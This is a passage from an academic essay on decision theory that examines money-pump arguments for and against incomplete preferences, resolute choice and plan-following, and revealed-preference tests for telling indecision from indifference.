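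If they match, a bet on heads pays exactly when a bet on life does, so she no longer prefers heads to life. If they don't match, a bet on life pays exactly when a bet on tails does. If she would then like tails at least as much as heads, she would also like the bet on life at least as much as the bet on heads, so she would lose her original preference for heads whatever she learned. If she would instead prefer heads to tails, the same reasoning shows that she would lose her preference for tails over the bet against life. Either way, she can foresee losing a preference, and Elga and Gustafsson argue that this leaves her open to a money pump. Their argument assumes completeness. For agents with incomplete preferences, such as those who follow Levi's or Bewley's theory, they refer to Gustafsson's book and to a later argument of his.

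### Why the first swap may be irrational

Gustafsson begins his own argument against incomplete preferences with the Single-Souring Money Pump, where he thinks a rational person would refuse to give up law and so would lose nothing. But the principle that protects her there causes her to lose out in a longer sequence of choices.

He calls the principle Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. Suppose that an agent can either take X now or move on to a choice between X⁻ and Y. She prefers X to X⁻, and she does not prefer Y to X⁻. If she knows what choices she faces, the principle requires her to take X. He derives it from four premises:

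- Decision-Tree Separability: only what the agent can still reach matters.
- The Irrationality of Single Sourings: it is irrational to pass up X and then choose X⁻, if one knew about both choices in advance. (This is a claim about the pair of choices, not about either one.)
- The Principle of Future-Choice Independence: whether an option, belief or preference is rational now does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later, although it may depend on what she now expects to choose.
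- The Principle of Rational Decomposition: if an agent whose beliefs and preferences are not irrational makes an irrational sequence of choices, at least one of those choices is irrational.

The derivation is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that the chooser swaps law for the clarinet and violates no requirement of rationality. Her beliefs and preferences are then not irrational.
2. Now consider what would be true if she went on to swap the clarinet for soured law. She would have the same beliefs and preferences as she actually has when she hears each offer, and by Future-Choice Independence they would still not be irrational.
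3. By the Irrationality of Single Sourings, the two swaps together would be irrational. By Rational Decomposition, at least one of them would be irrational taken singly.
4. It would not be the swap of the clarinet for soured law. By Decision-Tree Separability, only those two careers matter at that point, and she prefers neither to the other.
5. So it would be the swap of law for the clarinet. By Future-Choice Independence, whether that swap is irrational does not depend on what she does afterwards. It is therefore irrational even if she keeps the clarinet contract, which contradicts the supposition.

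Gustafsson rejects one argument for blaming the later swap, even though that swap brings in the pay cut. The argument uses forward induction, in which the agent assumes that her past choices were rational. Our chooser would then have to keep the clarinet contract, because taking soured law would mean that she had foolishly given up law at full pay. Gustafsson replies that full pay is no longer available by then, so having once had it is a sunk cost. He also considers which choice she would regret. Only the earlier swap gave up a contract that she prefers to the one she ended up with.

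He offers a less conclusive argument for a broader rule, precautionary backward induction. Giving up law cannot lead to anything she prefers to law but may lead to soured law, so it has a potential downside and no potential upside. Under the rule, it is irrational to choose X over Y if X might rationally lead to something the agent disprefers to a possible result of Y, and Y could not rationally lead to anything she disprefers to a possible result of X.

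This rule also applies to missed gains. In the single-sweetening case, if a chooser who follows maximality swaps law for the clarinet, she might end up with L⁺ and could not end up with anything she disprefers to law, so the rule requires her to swap. The narrower principle does not apply to that case.

### The Precaution Money Pump

Precaution can protect our chooser only if one of her options is safe, and in the Dual-Souring Money Pump neither is. If she gives up law at the start, she next chooses between the clarinet (C) and soured law (L⁻), so she may end up with L⁻ when she could have had L. If she keeps law, she next chooses between it and the clarinet career with a $1,000 pay cut (C⁻), so she may end up with C⁻ when she could have had C. But she may also avoid both losses, so this pump is non-forcing too.

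Gustafsson's forcing pump uses four offers. The chooser starts with the law contract and knows the whole sequence in advance. The trader stops making offers as soon as the chooser accepts one. None of the pay cuts is large enough to make her prefer one career to the other.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | keeps law with a $1,000 pay cut (L⁻) | hears the second offer |
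| Second | keeps law with a $2,000 pay cut (L⁻⁻) | hears the third offer |
| Third | swaps law for the clarinet (C) | hears the fourth offer |
| Fourth | swaps law for the clarinet with a $1,000 pay cut (C⁻) | keeps law at full pay (L) |

She can keep her contract for free by refusing everything. To see why she will not, we work backward:

- At the fourth offer she chooses between C⁻ and L. She has a gap between them, so neither choice is irrational.
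- At the third offer she can take C, or move on to a choice between C⁻ and L. C⁻ is a soured version of C, and she does not prefer L to C⁻. Precaution therefore requires her to take C.
- At the second offer she can take L⁻⁻, or refuse and, as she now predicts, take C. She has a gap between them, so neither choice is irrational.
- At the first offer she can take L⁻, or move on to what is in effect a choice between L⁻⁻ and C. L⁻⁻ is a soured version of L⁻, and she does not prefer C to L⁻⁻. Precaution therefore requires her to take L⁻.

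So she gives up $1,000 to keep a contract she already had. If her preferences are not sensitive to small differences in money, the trader can add earlier rounds with larger payments, and open by offering to go away for a large sum.

Like the pump with repeated offers, this one might seem to require the chooser to trust her own rationality even after an irrational choice. It is not BI-terminating, since she may rationally refuse the second offer and move on to the third. But Gustafsson shows that it needs no more trust than the Upfront Money Pump does:

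1. Suppose that she could refuse the first three offers without being irrational. At the fourth she might then choose C⁻ or L, so precaution makes it irrational to refuse the third. This contradicts the supposition.
2. Suppose that she could refuse the first two offers without being irrational. By step 1, it would be irrational to refuse the third, so she would take C. At the second offer she might then choose L⁻⁻ or C, so precaution makes it irrational to refuse the first. This contradicts the supposition.
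3. Suppose that she could refuse the first offer without being irrational. By step 2, it would be irrational to refuse the second, so she would take L⁻⁻. But she prefers L⁻ to L⁻⁻, so refusing the first offer was irrational after all.

Like the argument against cyclic preferences, this one relies on the Principle of Unexploitability and the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability to get from the agent's payment to the conclusion that its preferences are irrational.

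One step in the argument, however, does not involve exploitation. Someone who refuses C at the third offer and then accepts C⁻ ends up with a worse clarinet contract than one she turned down, but she has not paid for something she already had, because her own contract was for law. The Principle of Unexploitability does not rule this out, but the Irrationality of Single Sourings, which Gustafsson notes is more general, does.

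This is in tension with his view that following a dominated plan does not by itself show irrationality. He could answer that the principle covers only pairs of choices, so the endless series of dollar offers is not a counterexample. But a critic who thinks that only exploitation is irrational can reject the step at the third offer. The chooser might then reach the fourth offer and keep law at full pay, and she would not be required to pay $1,000 at the start.

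### A sequence with no irrational step

Rabinowicz challenged Rational Decomposition in 2012 by picturing an agent with incomplete preferences as undecided between several complete rankings. Our chooser might be undecided between one ranking that puts the clarinet above law and soured law, and another that puts the clarinet below both. Swapping law for the clarinet is rational on the first ranking, and swapping the clarinet for soured law is rational on the second. But both rankings put law above soured law, so making both swaps is irrational on either ranking. The sequence therefore seems irrational even though neither swap is.

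Gustafsson replies that the example relies on myopic choice. A chooser who looks ahead cannot judge the swap for the clarinet as though she were certain to keep it. Rabinowicz suggested a repair in which she is confident that she would keep the clarinet contract but turns out to be wrong.

Gustafsson replies that nobody can be guided by a ban on a sequence of choices that bans none of the individual choices, because we never choose a whole sequence at a single moment. The ban does not require the agent to refuse the clarinet when the trader offers it, or to refuse soured law when he offers that. If it did require her to refuse soured law, accepting it would be irrational, and the case would no longer be a counterexample.

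Elga had rejected a similar idea about his bets, that an agent may refuse either one but not both. He imagines Sally, who cares only about money and whose belief about the weather is very imprecise. In one situation, she has just refused Bet A and is considering Bet B. In the other, she is offered only Bet B. Taking Bet B would have the same consequences for her in both situations, and so would refusing it. Yet if refusing both bets is irrational, then refusing Bet B makes her less than perfectly rational in the first situation but not in the second.

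Mahtani is more sympathetic to this idea. It explains why an agent should not refuse two bets that belong together, while still allowing her to bet erratically in general. But it still needs a reply to Elga's objection.

Both objections assume that a requirement of rationality must make a difference to what someone should do at a particular moment. This is reasonable if such requirements exist to give advice. If they also serve to evaluate conduct, it is less clear why we could not call two choices foolish as a pair. Warren Quinn's "self-torturer" may seem to be an everyday example of this. He accepts a long series of payments, each for an increase in pain too small to notice, and ends up in agony. Gustafsson replies that such examples depend on cyclic preferences, which are already irrational. Rabinowicz's example does not depend on them, so it is harder to dismiss.

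### Pay cuts on both sides

The Precaution Money Pump also requires the gap between the careers to remain after a pay cut to either one, so Gustafsson assumes that insensitivity to sourings is symmetrical. If our chooser instead preferred law to any worsened version of the clarinet career, she would keep law at full pay at the fourth offer. Refusing the clarinet at the third offer would then no longer expose her to a loss, and the argument for paying at the start would fail.

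His point that a hard comparison should stay hard after a small loss on either side is one reason for the assumption. A more formal reason applies to any agent whose preferences can be represented by a set of utility functions. If one function ranks law strictly higher and another ranks the clarinet strictly higher, a small enough loss on either side reverses neither ranking, so the gap remains.

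The assumption can still fail for an agent whose preferences do not fit the formula, or for one that cares only about things that come in large units. But the loss may be in anything the agent cares about, so a small enough loss should exist for most agents with gaps in their preferences. Rejecting this assumption is therefore not a promising way to defend incomplete preferences in general.

### An agent that knows what it will choose

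An agent may have a settled way of choosing between options it cannot rank. Suppose the chooser always keeps the contract she has when she prefers neither, and knows this about herself. In the Single-Souring Money Pump, she is then certain that if she swapped law for the clarinet, she would keep the clarinet. Since she does not prefer law to the clarinet, it is hard to see what she needs to guard against.

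The same habit undermines the longer argument. She knows that at the fourth offer she would keep law rather than take C⁻. At the third offer she would therefore be choosing between the clarinet and law, and would keep law. Refusing the first or second offer would then also lead to law at full pay, which she prefers to either pay cut, so she refuses all four offers and pays nothing.

Gustafsson answers that his derivation of Minimal Unidimensional Precaution assumes nothing about what the agent believes she will do. If the four premises are true, the conclusion holds even for someone who is certain of her later choice. He suspects that the objection gets its appeal from a different idea, that it would be irrational for her to break her habit when the time comes. That idea would block the argument, but it contradicts Decision-Tree Separability because it makes what is rational depend on something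 other than the remaining options, as would a requirement to keep to a plan for its own sake.

This reply shows that the objector must reject one of the premises, but not that she would be wrong to do so. Suppose the chooser has excellent evidence that she always keeps what she has. She swaps law for the clarinet, expecting to keep it, but this time she gives in and takes soured law. By separability, taking soured law was not irrational. Giving up law does not look irrational either, since her evidence made it reasonable to predict that she would keep the clarinet.

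This is in effect Rabinowicz's repaired example, and it also casts doubt on the Irrationality of Single Sourings. That principle requires only that the agent know which offers she will face, not how she will respond to them. Gustafsson rightly refuses to count a loss as a sign of irrationality when the exploiter knows something that the agent does not. Here nobody knows more than she does, but she still loses because of something she did not know. We could call her unlucky and deny that the pair of swaps was irrational. The derivation would then fail without any appeal to plans or habits.

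The objection does not even require certainty. Suppose that she thinks there is a probability q that she would swap the clarinet for soured law, and that she ranks lotteries by the multi-utility formula. On her two utility functions, the clarinet scores 4 and 10, and soured law scores 9 and 3. Giving up law is then a lottery with these expected utilities:

- on the first function, 4(1 − q) + 9q = 4 + 5q, compared with 10 for keeping law;
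- on the second function, 10(1 − q) + 3q = 10 − 7q, compared with 4 for keeping law.

Keeping law ranks higher than giving it up on the first function whatever q is, but on the second only if q is above 6/7. So unless she thinks it very likely that she would take the pay cut, she has a gap between the two, and either choice seems open to her. Precaution forbids giving up law however small q is.

The calculation shows a weakness in the claim that giving up law has no potential upside. She cannot end up with anything she prefers to law, but the clarinet is much better than law on the second function, and this matters when she ranks lotteries. The claim would be convincing if she were indifferent between the two careers, because any chance of a pay cut would then make giving up law worse than keeping it. If she instead has a preferential gap between them, a chance of losing $1,000 need not make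 giving up law worse, just as a certain loss of $1,000 does not.

A defender of precaution can reply that the chooser may have no basis for assigning a probability to a choice that her preferences leave open, and that the four premises do not mention probabilities. This makes the principle more plausible for an agent that has no idea what it will do, but our chooser has a fixed habit, so she has some idea. Even if she is irrational to refuse the trader's first offer, as Gustafsson's argument implies, the trader gets no money from her.

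## Resolute choice and sticking to a plan

A chooser can escape the trader through habit, by always keeping her contract when she prefers neither option. She can also escape by deciding at the start to refuse his offers and sticking to that decision. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice and defended it from 1985 onwards, including in a 1990 book. Unlike a sophisticated chooser, a resolute one keeps to her plan even where she would have chosen differently without it. Rabinowicz accepted that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, so the dispute is about whether it is rational to be one.

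### What a plan can gain

*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray 2013) gives an example of what a sophisticated chooser can miss. (2013 is the date of an online copy. Jaffray wrote the paper earlier, for a conference on AI.) An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, because they know the odds for red.

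Suppose that someone dislikes unclear odds so much that she would give up a sure $2 to have her chance of $100 depend on red instead of black or yellow. Before anyone draws a ball, someone will toss a fair coin. With illustrative sums, her options are these:

- She can bet now. She then gets $1 for certain, plus $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow.
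- She can wait for the toss. If the coin lands heads, she chooses between $100 if the ball is red, and a sure $2 plus $100 if the ball is black. If it lands tails, she has the same choice with yellow in place of black.

The bet available now gives her exactly a one-in-three chance of the $100, since the coin is equally likely to pick black or yellow. Waiting, then betting on black after heads and on yellow after tails, would pay $1 more than betting now, whatever happens. But a sophisticated bettor foresees that once the coin has landed, she would bet on red, because the odds for black alone or yellow alone are unclear. Waiting would then give her a one-in-three chance of $100 with nothing added, so she bets now. A resolute bettor waits and bets as planned.

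To do this, she has to let her choice depend on things that can no longer happen. Suppose the choice after tails had been between red and black instead, and betting now had paid nothing. Her best plan would probably have been to bet on red either way. After heads, she faces the same two bets in both versions, but keeping to her plan means betting on black in the original version and on red in the new one. This violates Decision-Tree Separability, which Jaffray treats as something one must give up to choose resolutely.

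McClennen describes a resolute agent as reaching "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves". Sophisticated choice is how players in game theory behave when they cannot cooperate, so McClennen has to explain why a later self would follow an earlier self's plan. Jaffray suggests that successive selves should find cooperation easier than strangers do, because they share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from each other.

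The philosopher David Gauthier proposed a test for when to keep to a plan. On Gustafsson's account of it, an agent should follow a plan if it prefers the result to what it would have got by never adopting one. In the Upfront Money Pump, an academic starts with a full professorship (A). Without a plan, he pays the dean to go away and ends up with A⁻, but if he plans to refuse every offer and does so, he keeps A for free. He prefers A to A⁻, so by this test he should follow the plan to the end, even when the dean's last offer is a contract he likes better than A.

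The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that options an agent has passed up, and risks it has already run, can matter to what it should do now. In his best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than choose between them herself. Abigail wins the toss. If the mother ignored the result, she would want to toss again. Instead she gives the treat to Abigail, which seems rational.

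### Finding a plan worth keeping

An agent that means to keep to a plan has to find a good one first. It could compare every plan in the tree, but Jaffray points out that this can take too much computation even for medium-sized problems. Backward induction is much quicker, but it works by ignoring the rest of the tree. Jaffray combines the two, aiming to avoid plans that are dominated in a stricter sense than the one used so far. Here, a plan is dominated if another plan does at least as well whatever happens, and better in at least one case.

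In Jaffray's first method, the only promise each self makes is to take only steps that belong to at least one undominated plan. The agent removes all other steps from the tree and applies backward induction to what is left. It will then never pay to return to a position it has already been in, and never pay to avoid receiving information. But it may still follow a dominated plan, because each of its steps can belong to some undominated plan even though the whole sequence does not.

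The second method is more demanding for the agent's later selves, who may have to follow a recommendation they dislike. The agent assigns positive weights to the possible events and treats them as probabilities. It then uses backward induction to find the plan with the highest average payoff on those weights, and repeats this for many sets of weights. No plan found this way is dominated. Next, the agent works back through the part of the tree that these plans cover, keeping at each point whichever of them it likes best by its own standards. Later selves follow the resulting recommendation, and the outcome is always undominated.

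### What happens when the agent wants to deviate

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice seems attractive only while its defenders leave the details vague. He finds six versions in the literature, which differ in what happens when an agent would otherwise want to depart from its plan.

Gustafsson attributes the Counter-Preferential Approach, on which the agent follows the plan even though it prefers not to, to Gauthier and Lara Buchak. He considers this irrational because an agent's preferences already reflect everything it cares about. He also rejects Gauthier's test, for a reason he credits to the philosopher Michael Bratman. When the dean makes his last offer, the academic's alternative to keeping A is no longer A⁻ but C, the assistant professorship. The academic prefers C to A, so following the plan no longer serves his ends.

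A defender could reply that agents sometimes do better by their own standards if they can override a preference. In the endless series of dollar offers, for example, a resolute person can decide to stop at a million dollars and keep the money. (Gustafsson limits his objection to choices among finitely many options and does not claim that it covers such cases.) The bettor with the urn, if resolute, also gains a dollar whatever happens. The academic would find this defence harder to use. He prefers A to A⁻, but he also prefers C to A, so his own standards do not settle which result he should be glad of.

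On the Revision Approach, which McClennen defended, adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences so that it no longer wants to deviate. The academic who plans to keep A comes to prefer A to the other contracts. Gustafsson replies that if the academic has to replace his preferences to avoid paying, the original ones still seem irrational, so the money pump succeeds as an argument even though it doesn't take his money. Gustafsson takes the same view of an empirical finding that people do not let an exploiter go on taking their money. If they stop the exploiter by revising their preferences, they seem to have learned that their original preferences were irrational, which is what the arguments were meant to show.

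He also objects that revising one's preferences is an extra option at the first offer, which the original decision tree did not contain. If we add that option with a high enough cost, the academic will reject it and face the same pump as before. This may seem unfair, since anyone would do badly if charged for thinking in the way they need to, but someone with complete and acyclic preferences can keep A without revising anything, and so would never incur the charge.

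On the Constraint Approach, an agent who has adopted a plan can no longer depart from it, like Odysseus tied to the mast. Gustafsson doubts that a decision alone can take away someone's ability to change his mind. If it can, constraining oneself is another extra option, to which we can again attach a cost. People do sometimes bind themselves, for example by putting savings in an account they cannot open until a certain date. This is a sensible way to avoid a loss, but it changes which choices are available later, so it does not show how to choose when the original choices remain available.

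On the Second-Order Approach, the academic keeps his preferences among contracts but also has a higher-order preference for being steadfast, which outweighs them. Gustafsson replies that the axioms of expected utility theory apply to overall preferences, which should already include how much the academic cares about steadfastness. The natural fix is the Fine-Grained Approach, which counts keeping to the plan as part of the outcome. At the last offer, the academic then chooses between keeping A as planned and taking C by breaking his plan. He may prefer to keep A even though he would otherwise prefer C.

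Gustafsson answers that it is irrational to care about an old plan for its own sake. The academic's reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply at the last offer, and having decided to do something is not itself a reason to do it. He gives a similar answer to someone who hates losing money to exploiters. Once the academic can no longer keep A for free, the loss is a sunk cost and should be ignored in the choice between B and A⁻.

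In the Upfront Money Pump, the academic might reply that he needs to refuse only the first offer, before he has paid anything. Gustafsson answers that the academic cannot lose money to the dean after refusing that offer, so his dislike of exploitation would no longer affect his choices. He therefore knows at the start that he will not keep A, and should treat it as already lost.

These answers depend on a claim about what a rational agent may care about, and Gustafsson admits that this claim goes beyond a purely formal decision theory. He allows some preferences about how an outcome came about. For example, he thinks Machina's mother may care whether her child got the treat fairly. He counts a fair distribution and an unfair one as different final outcomes, so her behaviour is compatible with separability. But if she may value fairness, it is not obvious why the academic may not, like many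 people, value being someone who keeps his resolutions.

Even if he may, this does little to defend cyclic preferences. An academic who cares enough about sticking to his plan prefers keeping A as planned to breaking his plan to take C. If the outcomes include whether he kept to his plan, his preferences at the last offer no longer complete the cycle.

### Plans that never conflict with a preference

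The remaining version, the Conservative Approach, is the most modest. An agent who has adopted a plan follows it as long as she does not prefer to deviate. Gustafsson attributes the idea to a 1995 paper by Rabinowicz. It does not help the academic, but it does help the chooser who cannot rank law (L) and the clarinet (C). The table compares their positions in the Upfront Money Pump and the Precaution Money Pump, supposing that each plans to refuse every offer. (In the academic's rows, C is the assistant professorship.)

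| Agent and offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent follows the plan | Does the agent prefer to accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic, first | A⁻ | A | No |
| Academic, second | B | A | No |
| Academic, third | C | A | Yes |
| Chooser, first | L⁻ | L | No |
| Chooser, second | L⁻⁻ | L | No |
| Chooser, third | C | L | No, a gap |
| Chooser, fourth | C⁻ | L | No, a gap |

The academic can keep his contract for free only if he at some point refuses something he strictly prefers, unless his preferences change first. The chooser never has to do this to keep hers. She prefers the result of her plan to the alternative at the first two offers, and at the last two she has no preference between them and follows her plan.

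The contrast holds in general. If an agent's preferences contain no cycles and only finitely many results are available, at least one result is maximal, meaning that she prefers no other available result to it. If she adopts a plan that leads to a maximal result, she will never prefer to deviate. Any result she preferred later would have been available at the start, and she would have preferred it then too, so the planned result would not have been maximal. The academic cannot find such a plan, because whichever contract he aims for, he prefers another.

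When chance events come between the choices, the guarantee also depends on Independence. Suppose our agent would prefer to deviate from her plan after a coin lands heads. By Independence, she would already have preferred, before the toss, a plan that differed only in including that deviation. The bettor with the urn violates Independence, and after the toss she does prefer to bet on red, even though her preferences are complete. Cycles and violations of Independence can therefore force a resolute agent to choose against a strict preference, but gaps alone cannot.

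The Conservative Approach does not specify which plan to adopt, and it can make a bad plan more harmful by leading the chooser to stick to it. Suppose she plans to swap law for the clarinet and then the clarinet for soured law. At the second offer, she does not prefer to keep the clarinet, so she carries out her plan and loses $1,000. She therefore needs to combine the approach with a rule for choosing plans, such as maximality, which would have ruled out this plan at the start.

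Gustafsson agrees that the Conservative Approach would block his argument for Completeness if it were a requirement of rationality. His argument relies on the claim that taking the soured clarinet contract (C⁻) at the fourth offer would not be irrational. But taking it would be irrational if rationality required the chooser to follow her plan wherever she does not prefer to deviate. Refusing the clarinet at the third offer could then lead only to law at full pay, so she would have nothing to guard against. His derivation of Minimal Unidimensional Precaution would fail for the same reason, because the later of two choices could be irrational for breaking the plan.

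If the approach were only permitted, it would not block the argument, because taking C⁻ would still not be irrational and Gustafsson could continue as before. Gustafsson says it is unclear whether Rabinowicz meant the approach as a requirement. Rabinowicz stressed that an agent may rationally expect to follow it later. An agent who expects this keeps her contract and her money, whether or not anything requires her to keep to her plan.

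### Refusing anything worse than a rejected option

In the debate about AI agents, a defender of incomplete preferences has proposed a related policy defined without reference to plans. Under this policy, an agent that has turned down an option never later chooses one it strictly disprefers to it. The agent needs to remember only the options it has rejected.

In the Single-Souring Money Pump, the chooser may swap the law contract for the clarinet contract because she does not prefer law. If the trader then offers her law with a $1,000 pay cut, the policy forbids her to accept, because she prefers the full-pay law contract she gave up. She keeps the clarinet contract and loses nothing. If she had never held the full-pay law contract and someone offered her a choice between the clarinet contract and the lower-paid law contract, she could take either.

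An agent that follows the policy never has to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it uses backward induction. Suppose the agent has turned down X to reach a choice between Y and Z.

1. A conflict would arise only if the policy ruled out Y, because the agent prefers X to Y, while the agent also preferred Y to Z.
2. By transitivity, it would then prefer X to Z as well.
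3. So it would prefer X to everything it could still get. With foresight, it would not have turned X down.

The same reasoning extends to longer sequences if the agent applies the policy with foresight at every step.

In the Precaution Money Pump, the policy forbids the chooser from accepting C⁻ at the fourth offer, because she has already turned down the clarinet at full pay. It also forbids her from accepting L⁻⁻ at the second offer, because she has already turned down L⁻. So if she refuses the first offer, she can end up only with law or the clarinet, both at full pay.

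But the policy does not by itself settle her response to the first offer, because she has not yet turned anything down. Suppose she expects that she would take the clarinet if she refused. She has a gap between the clarinet and L⁻, so the policy allows her to accept L⁻ and pay $1,000 to keep her own contract. Gustafsson's precautionary backward induction can serve as the further rule she needs. She disprefers L⁻ to L, which is a possible result of refusing, and she disprefers neither possible result of refusing to L⁻. So his rule, which required her to pay in the original argument, forbids her to pay once she follows the policy. A plan to keep law would also stop her from paying.

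The policy also allows the chooser to miss a result she prefers. Suppose the trader's second offer is law with an extra $1,000 (L⁺). The chooser can keep law (L) at the first offer, and so miss L⁺, without breaking the policy, because she has not turned down L⁺ before. A chooser who adopts only plans with maximal results avoids this, since she would not plan to end up with L when L⁺ is available.

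The academic could use the same policy to protect his money, but he would have to override a preference. After he refuses A⁻ at the first offer, the policy forbids him to accept B, because he prefers A⁻ to B. After he refuses B, it forbids him to accept C, because he prefers B to C. So he keeps A for free, although at the last offer he prefers C to A. The policy conflicts with his preferences, but not with the chooser's, because his are not transitive. One may still ask whether the chooser forms new preferences by following it.

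### Whether an old plan gives a reason

Gustafsson's reply to the Conservative Approach concerns the fourth offer, where the chooser could keep law as planned or take the clarinet with a pay cut (C⁻). When she adopted her plan, she did not prefer it to a plan that would end with C⁻. Presumably, she rejected the plan ending with C⁻ only because she could have had the clarinet at full pay. By the fourth offer, the full-pay contract is gone, so she no longer has that reason to reject C⁻. He sees nothing irrational in taking C⁻ then. Doing so makes her earlier refusal of the clarinet look irrational, but he thinks this doesn't affect what she should do now.

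This reply adds to Decision-Tree Separability an explanation of why the chooser's original reason no longer applies. But the explanation assumes that a reason for avoiding C⁻ stops applying once the better clarinet contract is no longer available. Someone who thinks that past options can matter to present choices would deny this, so Gustafsson needs independent support for separability to persuade her.

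His comparison with sunk costs provides some support, but the cases differ. We criticise someone for sitting through a dull film because she paid for the ticket, when she would rather be somewhere else. The chooser who keeps law at the fourth offer is not giving up anything she prefers. We should ignore the past when considering it would make us do something we like less, but it is less clear why she should ignore it when it only settles a choice her preferences leave open.

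His point about regret does not assume separability. A chooser who ends up with C⁻ will regret that she refused the clarinet at full pay, not that she gave up law. But people also regret choices that were reasonable when they made them, such as leaving an umbrella at home after a reliable forecast of sunshine. Refusing the clarinet was reasonable if she planned to keep law and had good reason to expect that she would follow the plan.

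The requirement to keep to a plan has its own drawback. Suppose a second person with the same preferences has made no plans and must choose between law and the clarinet with a pay cut. She may take either. Our chooser faces the same contracts and has the same preferences, but under the Conservative Approach she must take law. Elga's objection about Sally, who has just refused one bet and is considering another, applies here too. A defender of this approach has to say that two people whose positions differ only in their histories can be under different requirements.

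We can accept part of separability without accepting all of it. The Upfront Money Pump relies on the claim that if an agent strictly prefers one of its remaining options, its past gives it no reason to choose another. The Precaution Money Pump relies on a further claim, that the past is also irrelevant when the agent prefers neither remaining option. Someone who accepts only the first claim can agree with Gustafsson that cyclic preferences are irrational and still reject his argument for Completeness.

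## Whether avoiding the pump completes the preferences

An agent that refuses anything worse than an option it has already turned down avoids the money pump, but it also starts to look like an agent with complete preferences. Once our chooser has given up law at full pay (L) for the clarinet (C), she will always choose the clarinet over law with a pay cut (L⁻), just as someone who preferred C to L⁻ would. Critics of incomplete preferences conclude that the money-pump argument still succeeds. They hold that decision theory is about what agents do, so if the chooser acts as though she had ranked every option, it makes no difference that her underlying preferences are incomplete.

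Whether they are right depends on what we count as a preference, and on how much of her behaviour the policy actually fixes.

### Judgements and choices

Blume and colleagues report that people have often defended Completeness by saying that "people, in the end, make choices". If X ≿ Y means only that the agent would take X when forced to choose between them, then any agent who always picks something has complete preferences. Savage obtained completeness almost as easily by working with the relation "is not preferred to". Since nobody strictly prefers each of two options to the other, at least one of them is always not preferred to the other.

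Completeness of this kind means giving up Transitivity. Our chooser does not prefer L to C, and she does not prefer C to L⁻. If Savage's relation were transitive for her, she would not prefer L to L⁻, but she does.

Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, distinguished an agent's judgements about which options are better for it from the ranking an observer infers from its choices. Lederman calls these psychological and revealed preference, and notes that it is natural to regard only psychological preference as incomplete. Completeness is easy to argue for if preference is revealed preference, and the argument for Transitivity is plausible if it is psychological preference, but a defender of expected utility theory needs both axioms to hold of the same relation.

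Mandler's main result is that an agent with incomplete judgements can choose intransitively and still avoid bad outcomes by holding on to its status quo. We can see how this works if our chooser follows Bewley's inertia rule, giving up what she has only for something she prefers:

- if she has soured law, she refuses to swap it for the clarinet;
- if she has the clarinet, she refuses to swap it for law at full pay;
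- if she has soured law, she accepts law at full pay.

An observer who reads each choice as a ranking will conclude that she puts L⁻ above C, C above L, and L above L⁻. That is a cycle, like the academic's, but the dean could not make money from it. Every swap she makes takes her to something she judges better, and her judgements are transitive, so she never ends up with anything she disprefers to a contract she has held. (She can still miss a gain, as she did when the trader's second offer was law with an extra $1,000.)

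A critic could try to restore a complete ranking by including the status quo in the outcomes. The person choosing between law and the clarinet might then rank staying in soured law above moving to the clarinet, and staying with the clarinet above moving to law. But, like the academic's attempt to redescribe his contracts, this would make any behaviour fit some complete ranking. The objection is only interesting if the ranking is over the contracts themselves.

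### Telling indecision from indifference

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, asked how an observer who sees only choices could tell a gap from indifference. The standard theory of revealed preference assumes that if an agent may choose X when Y is available, then she may also choose X from any other menu that contains X and from which she may choose Y. Our chooser violates this assumption if she follows maximality. She may choose either option from a menu of soured law and the clarinet, but when law at full pay is added, she may no longer choose soured law, though she may still choose the clarinet.

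Eliaz and Ok replaced the assumption with a weaker one. If an agent rejects X from a menu, it must be willing to choose some option Y from that menu such that it never chooses X when Y is available. Our chooser satisfies this condition, because she never takes soured law when law at full pay is available. The condition still restricts behaviour, because an agent that chooses at random from every menu would usually violate it.

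The observer can then test for indifference by replacing one option with the other in each menu. If the chooser is indifferent, as a shopper is between two identical tins of soup, the replacement never affects what else she may choose. But she may choose soured law when the alternative is the clarinet and not when it is law at full pay. She is therefore not indifferent between law and the clarinet, even though she may choose either when they are the only options.

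This kind of theory also makes sense of some behaviour that looks inconsistent. In experiments on preference reversal, people often choose a safer bet over a riskier one but ask a higher price for the riskier bet. Blume and colleagues cite Eliaz and Ok for the claim that such reversals are consistent with rational choice under incomplete preferences. If someone can't rank either bet against a range of sums of money, the price she names need not show how she ranks the bets. *Choices without preferences* (2025) extends this approach to other well-known behavioural anomalies.

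The test is hard to run in practice because an observer sees what someone picks but not what else she might have picked. If she takes law on one day and the clarinet on another, the observer could suppose that she has a complete ranking and that her answers fluctuate a little. Cailloux and Destercke consider this defence of complete models, on which people deviate from their real ranking only through occasional random errors. Small sourings can also help distinguish the two explanations, since a pay cut in one career should noticeably shift how often she picks each if they are nearly tied, but need not if she has a preferential gap.

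Researchers often can't choose the menus either. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro 2025) studies what can be tested in that situation and finds that the problem becomes computationally hard without the assumption of completeness. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti 2025) shows that even aggregate data can contain evidence of incompleteness. Its model gives each alternative an upper and a lower utility, so some alternatives may not be comparable. Using an instrumental variable (roughly, an outside factor that affects choices without affecting how much people value the alternatives), a researcher can reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. The paper applies these methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

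So incomplete preferences can show up in behaviour. The question is whether they still do when the agent also protects itself from money pumps.

### What turning something down settles

A chooser compares four contracts: law and clarinet contracts at full pay (L and C), and the same contracts with a $1,000 pay cut (L⁻ and C⁻). She prefers each full-pay contract to the same contract with the pay cut, and has a preferential gap between every law contract and every clarinet contract. Her policy is never to choose an option if she has already turned down one she prefers to it. The table shows what this policy lets her choose from various menus.

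| Menu | Nothing turned down | L turned down | L and C both turned down |
|---|---|---|---|
| L or C | either | either | either |
| L or C⁻ | either | either | L |
| L⁻ or C | either | C | C |
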